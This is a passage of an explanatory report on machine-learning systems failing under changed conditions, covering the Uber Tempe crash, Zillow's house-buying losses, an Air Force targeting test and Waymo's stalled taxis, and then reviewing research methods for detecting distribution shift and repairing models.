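Armies, car companies and property firms rarely open their records to researchers the way hospitals do, so much of the public evidence about their systems consists of accounts of single failures. The four cases below come from a general's remarks, an accident investigation, a company's statements to investors (and the lawsuit that followed), and a company blog post. In each case, a system that had seemed to work did badly after something changed, but the evidence for why is much stronger in some cases than in others.

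### Missiles seen from above

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The military news site Defense One first reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, Simpson said, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

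The 90% was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. The article reports that the program performed well under perfect conditions but gives no figure, so the size of the drop in performance is unknown.

A recognition program usually calculates its confidence from the same learned weights as its answer, so weights that don't suit a new view can make both unreliable. Suppose a unit sends an analyst every identification with a confidence below 80%. If the program reports about 90% for nearly everything, the analyst will see hardly any of its mistakes.

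The factors the system relied on most likely came to indicate something else when the viewing angle changed. An outline or a patch of shadow that marks a missile from the side may belong to a truck when seen from directly above. Simpson blamed the training data, and Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the article, says that systems become brittle when too many training images share one vantage point.

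But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. If each new image contained four missiles and the program could report only one, it would find 25% of the missiles without misreading anything. It is unclear from Simpson's remarks whether "accurate" meant the share of missiles the program found or the share of its identifications that were correct.

The article contains no test data, and the Air Force does not appear to have published any. Military Times also overstated the story in 2026 when it wrote that the program had scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", since Defense One describes only a test. The evidence for this case is one official's recollection of an experiment that outsiders can't examine.

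### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

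The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and from its tracking history, or where the sensors had already detected it. For instance, the software normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

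Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using that object's tracking history. It then had only the object's current position, which doesn't show where the object is heading. It treated anything it classified as "other" as stationary. The table shows how it handled the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
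| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary and along the left lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time the woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane. After most changes in how it classified her, the software treated her as a stationary object. Once a classification had lasted a moment, it treated her as traffic in the next lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet from the point of collision and travelling at about 45 miles an hour. The software could have stopped it in roughly 140 feet without exceeding its own braking limits.

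She was also in a place where the designers had not planned for pedestrians. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still have used her speed to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The car had measured her movement, but the software ignored the measurements, which makes this a case of an unused factor. The cause was a rule the engineers had written, not a lack of examples as with the lender's payment holidays. The rule probably does little harm when an object's class is obvious from the start, as with a car ahead, but it failed with a person pushing a bicycle at night, whose class kept changing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history even when its class changes.

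The NTSB named a different probable cause: the operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone instead of the road. She glanced down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak oversight of its operators.

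The braking rules made matters worse. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second without warning the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

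Volvo's emergency braking system was off whenever Uber's software drove the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the braking system on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

The woman might have lived if any one of several things had been different, and the software's handling of her path was only one of them. But the logs record each time the software reclassified her and what it predicted next, so this part of the explanation does not depend on anyone's memory or interpretation.

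### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses for cash in 2018, then renovating and reselling them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on Zillow Group's earnings call (2021) that the business needed accurate forecasts of house prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested this idea with historical data and simulations, and had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 but expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth.

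The housing market had cooled in between. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seems to have been most active. In May 2021, sales of these homes were 48% higher than a year earlier, but by the autumn that growth had fallen to about 3%. These figures don't directly measure prices, though a fall in demand usually slows price growth too.

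Zillow kept buying homes, acquiring 9,680 in the third quarter and selling 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported that Barton told investors the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible".

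Barton's account suggests that the model may have given recent price growth a weight that no longer suited the market. Suppose a model learns that prices will keep rising at their recent rate of 1% a month. It predicts that a house worth $400,000 today will sell for about $416,000 in four months, and the company pays $410,000. If growth speeds up to 2% a month, the house sells for about $433,000 and the company makes a larger profit than expected. If growth stops, the house sells for $400,000 and the company loses $10,000 before costs. The same weight on recent growth produces both errors, which would fit the swing from an unusually large profit to a loss. Zillow's statements don't describe the model's factors, so this is an inference.

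The shareholders who sued Zillow gave a different explanation, which a judge summarized in a 2024 order reprinted in the appendix to Zillow Group's petition to the Supreme Court (2026). They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster. Under this programme, managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow credited the increase to better pricing models and strong demand.

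Adding 7% to an offer on a $400,000 house raises it by $28,000. An increase of that size on every offer could account for the whole loss Zillow expected in the fourth quarter, even if the forecasts had been perfect. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and the average may have been much lower. If the claim is true, people caused part of the model's apparent failure by overruling it.

The shareholders also alleged that Zillow cut the rates it paid contractors, many of whom then refused the work, so unrenovated houses piled up. Zillow acknowledged a backlog, which it attributed to shortages of labour and supplies and to its own planning. Such a delay can make a purchase unprofitable even when the forecast was accurate. If the model correctly predicts the price in four months but the house takes eight to sell, the company is exposed to four months of price changes that the forecast didn't cover.

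Adverse selection could also have contributed. An owner knows about the damp cellar or the noisy neighbour, which the model may not account for. Suppose the model values 1,000 houses, each truly worth $400,000, and overvalues half of them by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but if only the owners of the overvalued houses accept the company's offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Because owners decide whether to sell using information the model omits, its overvaluations are concentrated in the company's purchases.

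Simply Wall St, a website for investors, proposes this explanation but calls it speculation. It is consistent with a figure from the earnings call, that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to Zillow. But adverse selection was presumably present in the spring too, when the company made an unusually large profit, so it can't explain the swing alone. It could have become worse as the market cooled, because an offer based on spring prices would tempt more owners in the autumn.

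If a judge approves the settlement that Zillow reached in October 2026, no trial will decide between these explanations. The company agreed to pay $212.5 million (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). It admitted no wrongdoing (Stempel, *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif*), and its lawyers denied fraud. Each side's account also suited its interests. A company would rather tell investors that prices were unpredictable than that it had overbid on purpose, and the shareholders needed to show that Zillow had misled them.

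There is strong evidence that Zillow paid too much, and its forecasts probably got worse when the market turned. It is not known how much of the loss came from the forecasts. Barton said the company could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive not to expect more such events.

### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

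Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also asks for confirmation before it proceeds, and a human answers, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many of them asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

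Waymo says the same approach had worked in smaller outages. A hypothetical example shows how it could still fail in a citywide one. Suppose ten employees can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in all. If a small outage produces five requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. If a citywide outage produces 30, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to be answered. The company would have noticed little difference between five and nearly 20 requests a minute, so small outages would have given it no warning.

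The stopped cars can then make the jam worse. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

The main failure here was that the cars did not account for how many others were requesting confirmation at the same time. According to Waymo, each car had too little information about the wider outage to do so. A request causes little delay when few cars send one but a long delay when hundreds do, so requests that were reasonable at any one junction could still be harmful when the whole fleet sent them.

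Waymo's confirmation rules were also out of date. The company had chosen its level of caution early in its deployment and said after the outage that it was adjusting the rules to suit its current scale. Even if each car is only as cautious as before, a larger fleet may send more requests than a small team can handle.

Waymo paused the service during the outage and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The software change adds the missing factor but removes some of the protection that confirmation provided. The post, published three days after the outage, reports no test of whether the cars could cross as safely with fewer checks.

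In its post explaining its own failure, Waymo named the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals as the main causes of the gridlock. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic at some junctions and human drivers were stuck too. The post doesn't give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of stopped cars, so an outsider can't tell how many cars stopped because of the backlog and how many were caught in traffic.

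### From single cases to failure rates

A case report can establish that a mechanism occurs if the records show each step, as Uber's logs do. Without such records, even the kind of failure may be uncertain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a 2026 case in which the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. This may be another case of software not using a relevant factor, but human error may also have caused or contributed to the mistake. Under American doctrine, commanders decide what to strike, and it is unclear whether analysts carried out an optional check of the intelligence.

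Even a well-documented case is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, which gives one fatal crash in 50,000 trips. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 9,000 trips to one in two million. The estimate is also biased upwards, because the crash is the reason for examining this route. It leaves out any occasions when the software lost track of a pedestrian but the operator braked or the pedestrian stepped back.

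Collecting more cases from the news would not solve this problem. Reporters had a reason to cover Waymo's cars when they blocked a city's streets, but much less reason to cover the smaller outages in which the same rule worked. News stories therefore can't show whether systems that use few factors fail more often than systems that use many. That comparison also requires counting the times when conditions changed and the system kept working.

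## Tests of methods for noticing that the context has changed

A lender does not learn whether a loan was a mistake until months after approving it. It would like an earlier warning, based on the applications and the model's scores, which it can see immediately. Only some changes in context can produce such a warning.

### What the inputs cannot reveal

A monitor that uses only inputs calculates a number from each batch of recent applications and raises an alarm if the number is unusual. If the relationship between the factors and repayment changes while the applications look the same, as when incomes kept the same distribution through the recession in the worked example, the monitor raises an alarm exactly as often as before. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it catches 5% of these changes, however many borrowers default. Giving it the model's scores doesn't help, because the model calculates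 them from the same inputs.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a monitor for prior-fitted networks, a class of pretrained models for tables that includes TabPFN. They took cases from ten datasets and reassigned the outcomes without changing the factors, which in a yes-or-no task turns every yes into a no. The table shows six of the datasets. The AUC measures how well the monitor distinguishes changed batches from unchanged ones.

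| Dataset | AUC, no change | AUC, relationship changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.51 | 0.51 | −64.9 |
| Credit default | 0.57 | 0.56 | −66.5 |
| Diabetes readmission | 0.55 | 0.54 | −77.3 |
| Bank marketing | 0.61 | 0.60 | −82.7 |
| Bird photographs | 0.56 | 0.56 | −98.2 |
| Forest cover | 0.57 | 0.79 | −87.2 |

Across the ten datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of them the monitor's AUC stayed within 0.03 of what it was when nothing had changed. The exception was the forest cover dataset, where the sampling method had also slightly altered the inputs, and the monitor detected that.

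The researchers also changed how common each outcome was, without changing what cases with each outcome looked like. This barely affected accuracy. Yet the monitor, which had missed a collapse in accuracy, reacted strongly to this change, with an AUC of 0.92 or higher on seven of the ten datasets.

The main result was logically certain before the test, and the change tested was unrealistic, since no recession turns every good borrower into a defaulter. Real changes usually alter the inputs at least slightly. When restaurants close, for example, applicants' debts also rise. A monitor's value therefore depends on how often changes in the inputs accompany a loss of accuracy, which only tests on realistic changes can show.

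### Stress tests before use

Before a system goes into use, there are no new inputs to monitor, but a team can work out which changes would reduce its performance most. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) presents a method for doing this that needs only the training data and a judgement about what might change and by how much.

In one example, a model uses a laboratory test to predict whether a patient has a disease. Half of the patients are sick, and doctors order the test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The order itself is therefore evidence of disease, as it was in Epic's first sepsis model. For a patient with no test, the model predicts a 27% chance of disease.

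Suppose the hospital now orders more tests for everyone, or fewer. The method estimates the effect from the old data by comparing the model's loss on tested and untested patients who are equally sick. This gives a slope and a curvature:

estimated loss = current loss + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

Here δ is the change in the log odds of ordering a test. With the example's settings, the current loss is 0.538, the slope is −0.026 and the curvature is 0.082. The table compares the estimate with the loss the model would actually have.

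| Share of patients tested | δ | Actual loss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −2 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 31% | −1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% (training) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 69% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 84% | 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The estimate is good for moderate changes and too pessimistic for large ones, but it correctly shows that a fall in testing is the greater danger.

Dropping the test from the model as a precaution against changes in doctors' habits would reduce the loss only if the share of patients tested fell below about 16%. Without the test, the model would have no factors left to use, so it would predict 50% for everyone and have a loss of 0.69 at any testing rate. The original model's loss would be 0.68 if the hospital tested everyone, and would approach 0.81 if testing nearly stopped.

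The team must set sensible limits on the change. Without them, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, and the team learns nothing useful from that case.

Thams and colleagues also tested the method on artificial photographs of faces, where they could create the predicted change and measure its effect. The task was to predict gender, and the changes concerned attributes such as baldness and lipstick. On average, the worst change that the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, close to the predicted 86.3%. In one case that they examined more closely, none of 400 random changes of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

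A stress test has no false-alarm rate because it raises no alarms, but it can miss any change that the team didn't think of or that involves an unrecorded factor. A lender running one in 2019 is unlikely to have included payment holidays, and it couldn't have included the closure of employers it had no data on.

### Monitoring the inputs

Once the system is in use, a monitor can compare new cases with old ones. CALD, a monitor built by Nguyen and colleagues, does this indirectly. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's own predictions on the new cases while staying right on a set of old cases with known outcomes. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are different, the model can meet both goals more easily, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually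 low.

The team first runs CALD on 50 batches of familiar cases to find out what counts as unusual. Each check then needs only 128 new cases and doesn't require their outcomes, so a busy lender could run it daily. When nothing had changed, CALD raised a false alarm about 6.5% of the time, just under the theoretical limit of 7%.

The researchers then tested CALD and 15 other monitors on 14 changes of context in public datasets. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and the researchers counted the other seven as harmless. The figures below are averages of the rates they published.

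| Monitor | Alarms when the change was harmful | Alarms when the change was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with the model TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with the model TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| The model's confidence in its answers | 95% | 55% |
| Statistical comparison of old and new cases (MMD) | 94% | 83% |

CALD's best result is only moderately better than watching the model's confidence. Its results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. CALD raised an alarm for at least 92% of the batches on both bank marketing and diabetes readmission, although accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points on bank marketing and risen on diabetes readmission.

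These rates are also somewhat better than a lender could expect, because Nguyen and colleagues chose one of CALD's settings separately for each dataset, using examples of the changed data that a lender wouldn't have. With a fixed setting and TabPFN, CALD caught 80% of the harmful changes and raised false alarms for half of the harmless ones. When an alarm also required a drop in the model's confidence, CALD raised false alarms for only 17% of the harmless changes and still caught 77% of the harmful ones. But this extra check would suppress true alarms for a model that stays confident when it is wrong, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program reportedly did.

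Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, injected artificial changes into a table with 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The best of their five tests caught 80.4% of the stronger changes, with 3.2% false alarms. A common test that compares the columns one by one raised an alarm every time, even when nothing had changed, because the table included columns that worked like identification numbers, and their values always differed between the samples. When a change affected fewer than 0.6% of the rows, even the two most promising tests were unreliable.

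These rates do not apply to a monitor that uses only inputs. The table had no real outcome, so Pullu and colleagues built an artificial one from other columns and made it available to the tests. A lender would have to wait for repayments to get the equivalent. It could use the model's predictions instead, but these add no information to the inputs, so the monitor would again miss a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs themselves stayed the same.

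### Monitoring what drives the scores

Many changes in the inputs are irrelevant because the model gives the factor no weight. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore compare how much each factor contributes to the scores. For a weighted sum of unrelated factors, the contribution is

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

If the average applicant earns £25,000, an income of £30,000 contributes 5 points to the hypothetical lender's score. A factor with zero weight contributes nothing, so a change in that factor doesn't trigger an alarm.

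Testing contributions can also reveal a change in how factors are related. In one experiment, two factors each kept the same distribution, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases from each period, tests of the individual factors detected no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests of their contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The outcome depended on the product of the two factors, and the model, a set of boosted trees, could learn this relationship. In a plain weighted sum, the formula above gives each factor a contribution that depends on that factor alone, so testing contributions would not have detected the change either.

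Mougan and colleagues also present an example in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not. Their method detects this change only by comparing the old model with a second one trained on the new outcomes. If the lender keeps its old model, the same applications produce the same contributions, so the method has no difference to detect.

The method needs the model and both old and new inputs, and it can run as soon as a batch arrives. The experiments use artificial data and report single comparisons, so they don't show how often the method misses a change or raises a false alarm. The method also misses changes in factors the model doesn't use. When applicants first began to answer yes to the lender's question about payment holidays, the answer had zero weight, so this method would not have flagged the change. An ordinary comparison of the inputs would have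 flagged it immediately.

### Telling new customers from faulty records

A shift in the inputs can mean that customers have changed or that the system has begun to record them wrongly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity might fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening records and enters zero, an error that has no effect on whether they leave.

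The researchers tried two existing methods for estimating the model's current accuracy without new outcomes. Importance weighting, the standard way to reweight old cases, assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the way data is recorded has changed, and matches new records to old ones while keeping the old outcomes. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

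| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records read zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, or when both changes happened together, the team would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

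Leest and colleagues propose using the data pipeline's records to find out what broke, then reproducing the fault on old cases with known outcomes. Suppose a bank feed fails for half of the lender's applicants. The lender can blank out the same column for half of its old loans, reweight those loans to match the new applicants, and count the model's mistakes. It can then repeat the count without the blanks to estimate how much fixing the feed would help. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the data fault from the change in applicants generally improved both estimates.

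The method needs old cases with outcomes, new inputs and a record of the faults, but no new outcomes. In 2020, when missed payments were disappearing from credit files, a lender could have used it to estimate the effect by deleting some missed payments from its old records. The estimate would not have included any change in how borrowers in the same true circumstances repaid.

### Splitting a loss once outcomes arrive

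When outcomes begin to arrive, the lender can count its mistakes, which can reveal any change that costs it money. Suppose the share of approved loans that default has risen from 3% to 7%. If the lender raises an alarm when at least 11 of 200 loans default, it will miss this rise 17% of the time. If the rate is still 3%, it will raise a false alarm 4% of the time. However, the lender must wait until those 200 loans are old enough to judge.

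The count doesn't show the cause, which the lender needs to know before deciding how to retrain. The lender can look for the cause by grouping its loans by score and comparing the two periods.

| Score | Share of approved loans, before | Share, after | Default rate, before | Default rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 80% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 60 to 79 | 20% | 50% | 7% | 10% |

The calculation has three steps:

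1. The old rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 7% = 3.0%.
2. With the new mix of scores and the old default rates, it would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 7% = 4.5%. Changed inputs therefore account for 1.5 points.
3. The new rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.0%. The remaining 2.5 points come from the changed relationship.

The order of the steps affects the result. Changing the default rates first and the mix second attributes 2.2 points to the relationship and 1.8 to the inputs, so an analyst should report both versions or their average. If the default rates rose because more employers had closed, recording the employer's status could also move much of the 2.5 points to changed inputs.

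*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* makes a similar split with formal tests, but it divides the distance between the old and new data instead of the loss:

total distance = distance between inputs + distance between relationships

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The method estimates it by training one program to tell new cases from old ones by their inputs, and another to do so by their inputs and outcomes together. The difference between the two estimates measures how much the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. The method requires cases with known outcomes from both periods, though it is meant for situations where new cases of this kind are scarce. The user chooses the false-alarm rate, say 5%. The method guarantees that rate in the test for changed inputs,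 but only approximates it in the test for a changed relationship, because that test relies on an estimate of how outcomes depend on inputs.

A distance can mislead about how much harm a change causes. For the lender's two groups, the distance is 0.223 for the inputs and 0.007 for the relationship, so the inputs account for 97% of the total, but the changed relationship caused more than half of the extra defaults. The changed relationship adds little to the distance because most borrowers repaid in both periods, so even a doubled default rate changes few outcomes.

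Both splits also work poorly if the new cases are unlike any of the old ones. If the lender had never approved anyone with a score below 60 and now does, it has no old default rate for that group. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) deals with this by pairing new cases with the most similar old ones. The average distance within the pairs measures how much the inputs changed, and the average difference in their outcomes measures how much the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. The method, DataShifts, also needs cases with known outcomes from both contexts.

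The method overestimates change in the relationship when outcomes are partly random. Suppose every borrower has a 10% risk of default in both periods. The relationship hasn't changed, but the outcomes will differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the pairs, so the method gives an estimate of 0.18. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears if the inputs fully determine the outcome and is limited if they nearly do. Loan repayment is much less predictable than that, so a lender would need to compare two periods with no change between them to learn what estimate is normal.

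DataShifts can combine the two estimates into an upper limit on the model's error in the new context:

new error ≤ old error + A × changed inputs + B × changed relationship

A depends on how sharply the model's predictions and its loss can change as their inputs change, and B on how sharply the loss can change with the outcome. Chen and Xia tested this limit on predictions of how well enzymes withstand heat, using a model trained on 60 enzyme families and applied to 120 others. For most families, the limit was slightly above the actual error, and the changed relationship contributed a large part of it. On a harder task with photographs, drawings and other styles of image, the limit was much further from the actual error, though the two still tended to rise and fall together. The tests did not measure how often an alarm based on the limit would be right.

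## Tests of repairs

Once a lender knows that its model has begun to fail, it can add the missing factor, remove factors that no longer predict outcomes, retrain the model on new cases, or stop using it for some decisions. Each repair requires information the lender may not have, such as outcomes from the new context or a good idea of what will change.

### Adding what the data leave out

Recording job security would have protected the lender in the recession example, but a lender that discovers a missing factor today has no record of it for old loans. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to get some of the missing information from a language model, which has learned a lot about jobs, places and incomes from its training text.

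One study used American census survey data for three yes-or-no predictions: whether a worker earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult still lives at last year's address, and whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. For each task, it trained models on data from each of 51 state-level areas and tested them on all the others, giving 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. Most of the performance lost between states came from changes in the relationship between the input factors and the outcome.

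A program wrote each person's row of data as plain sentences, such as "The age is 34". A language model turned the text into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and a small neural network learned to predict the outcome from those numbers. The network trained on data from 20,000 people in the old state, while the language model stayed fixed. The researchers used 32 people with known outcomes from the new state to choose the network's settings. In some runs, they continued the network's training on another 32.

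The table shows how often the network with embeddings beat all the methods that used the ordinary columns. It includes only pairs in which the best method beat the second-best by more than one point of F1, the accuracy measure used in the music-streaming example.

| Task | No further training | Further training on 32 local cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

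These figures count wins but don't show their size. In the 500 pairs per task where the relationship changed most, switching a neural network from ordinary columns to embeddings raised its F1 by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for address, but lowered it for insurance. Further training on 32 local cases then added 5.4 points for insurance, putting the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. XGBoost benefited from only the first 32 local cases, so the comparison somewhat favours the network. Across all 2,550 insurance pairs, further training added only 1.2 points.

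Public insurance may have been the hardest task because eligibility depends on state rules, which do not appear in a person's row of data. Zeng and colleagues tried to supply this background by adding an embedding of either Wikipedia's text on each state's economy or a description written by GPT-4. After further training, the Wikipedia text raised F1 for insurance by 1.4 points on average, but both kinds of text made the address predictions worse.

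The design of the experiment probably explains part of this. Each network trained on a single state, so the description was identical for all 20,000 people in its training data, and the network could not learn how outcomes vary with the description. A network trained on many states would have a better chance of learning this.

Sixty-four outcomes is a small number, but a lender would still wait months for them. Using all 64 to choose settings made the address and insurance predictions clearly worse than keeping half for further training, but it made little difference for income. All the tests moved a model between places, so they provide little evidence about a sudden change like the one in 2020.

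### Removing what will not last

A developer who has no outcomes from the new context can still try to build a model that doesn't depend on whatever will change. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) starts from a selection diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a square marker pointing to every factor that arises differently in different places.

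In one example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from two recorded factors, chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and also of heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin to many smokers. The records don't show who smokes. The square marker points to aspirin because hospitals differ in how they prescribe it to smokers.

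An ordinary model learns that aspirin users have more lung cancer, because more of them smoke. That pattern depends on the old hospital's prescribing policy. Dropping aspirin from the model does not solve the problem, because chest pain then becomes unreliable too. The pain that patients report depends on who takes aspirin, and so on the policy. The only list of factors completely safe from a policy change is an empty one, which gives every patient the average risk.

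Subbaswamy and colleagues keep both factors but cut the link between smoking and aspirin, a step they call graph surgery. Their model calculates the risk as if doctors had handed out aspirin without regard to smoking:

risk ∝ P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

Neither term on the right depends on the prescribing policy. Suppose half of the patients smoke, and 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have lung cancer, which is 12% overall. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, and 10% of those without. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, surgery gives a risk of

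(0.12 × 0.6) / (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.1) = 45%

At the old hospital, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin, so 16.8% of aspirin users have cancer. The ordinary model uses this rate, whereas surgery uses 12%, and the ordinary model's answer of 55% is correct. At a new hospital where 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers take aspirin, 7.2% of aspirin users have cancer.

| | Ordinary model | After surgery | True risk |
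|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| New hospital | 55% | 45% | 32% |

Surgery makes the prediction 10 points too low at the old hospital, where the ordinary model is right. At the new hospital, the prediction with surgery is 13 points too high, compared with 23 for the ordinary model. Surgery would be exactly right only at a hospital where aspirin use was unrelated to smoking.

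*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) measured the same trade-off on hospital records with an earlier version of the idea. The task was to detect a form of sepsis that affects the blood, which 388 of 27,633 patients had, using a clotting test, age, chronic conditions and treatments. Subbaswamy and Saria deliberately made the training data misleading by discarding about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis, so treatment looked like a strong sign of the disease. Their method removed the treatments from the model and replaced each clotting result with an estimate of what it would have been without the effects of treatment, chronic conditions and age.

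The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Patients in the test | Ordinary model | Unstable factors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in the same way as the training patients | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Not selected | 0.24 | 0.30 |

With removal, the hospital would lose 0.07 if nothing changed and gain 0.06 if this change occurred. If a point is worth the same in both cases, removal is worthwhile only when the chance of such a change is above 54%. This trade-off would have been hard to see from the AUC, which stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 throughout.

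This test favored the method, because the researchers created the change and knew which factor it would affect. They also ran simulations with increasingly inaccurate estimates of untreated values. When the errors were large enough, the repaired model did worse than the ordinary one at the new hospital as well as the old one.

A test on bike rentals comes closer to normal practice, because nobody knew the true diagram. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly rentals from the weather, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, in each of two years. They drew a plausible diagram in which the seasons alter the weather factors. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. But its eight published errors average 34.7, slightly worse than the 33.9 for ordinary regression.

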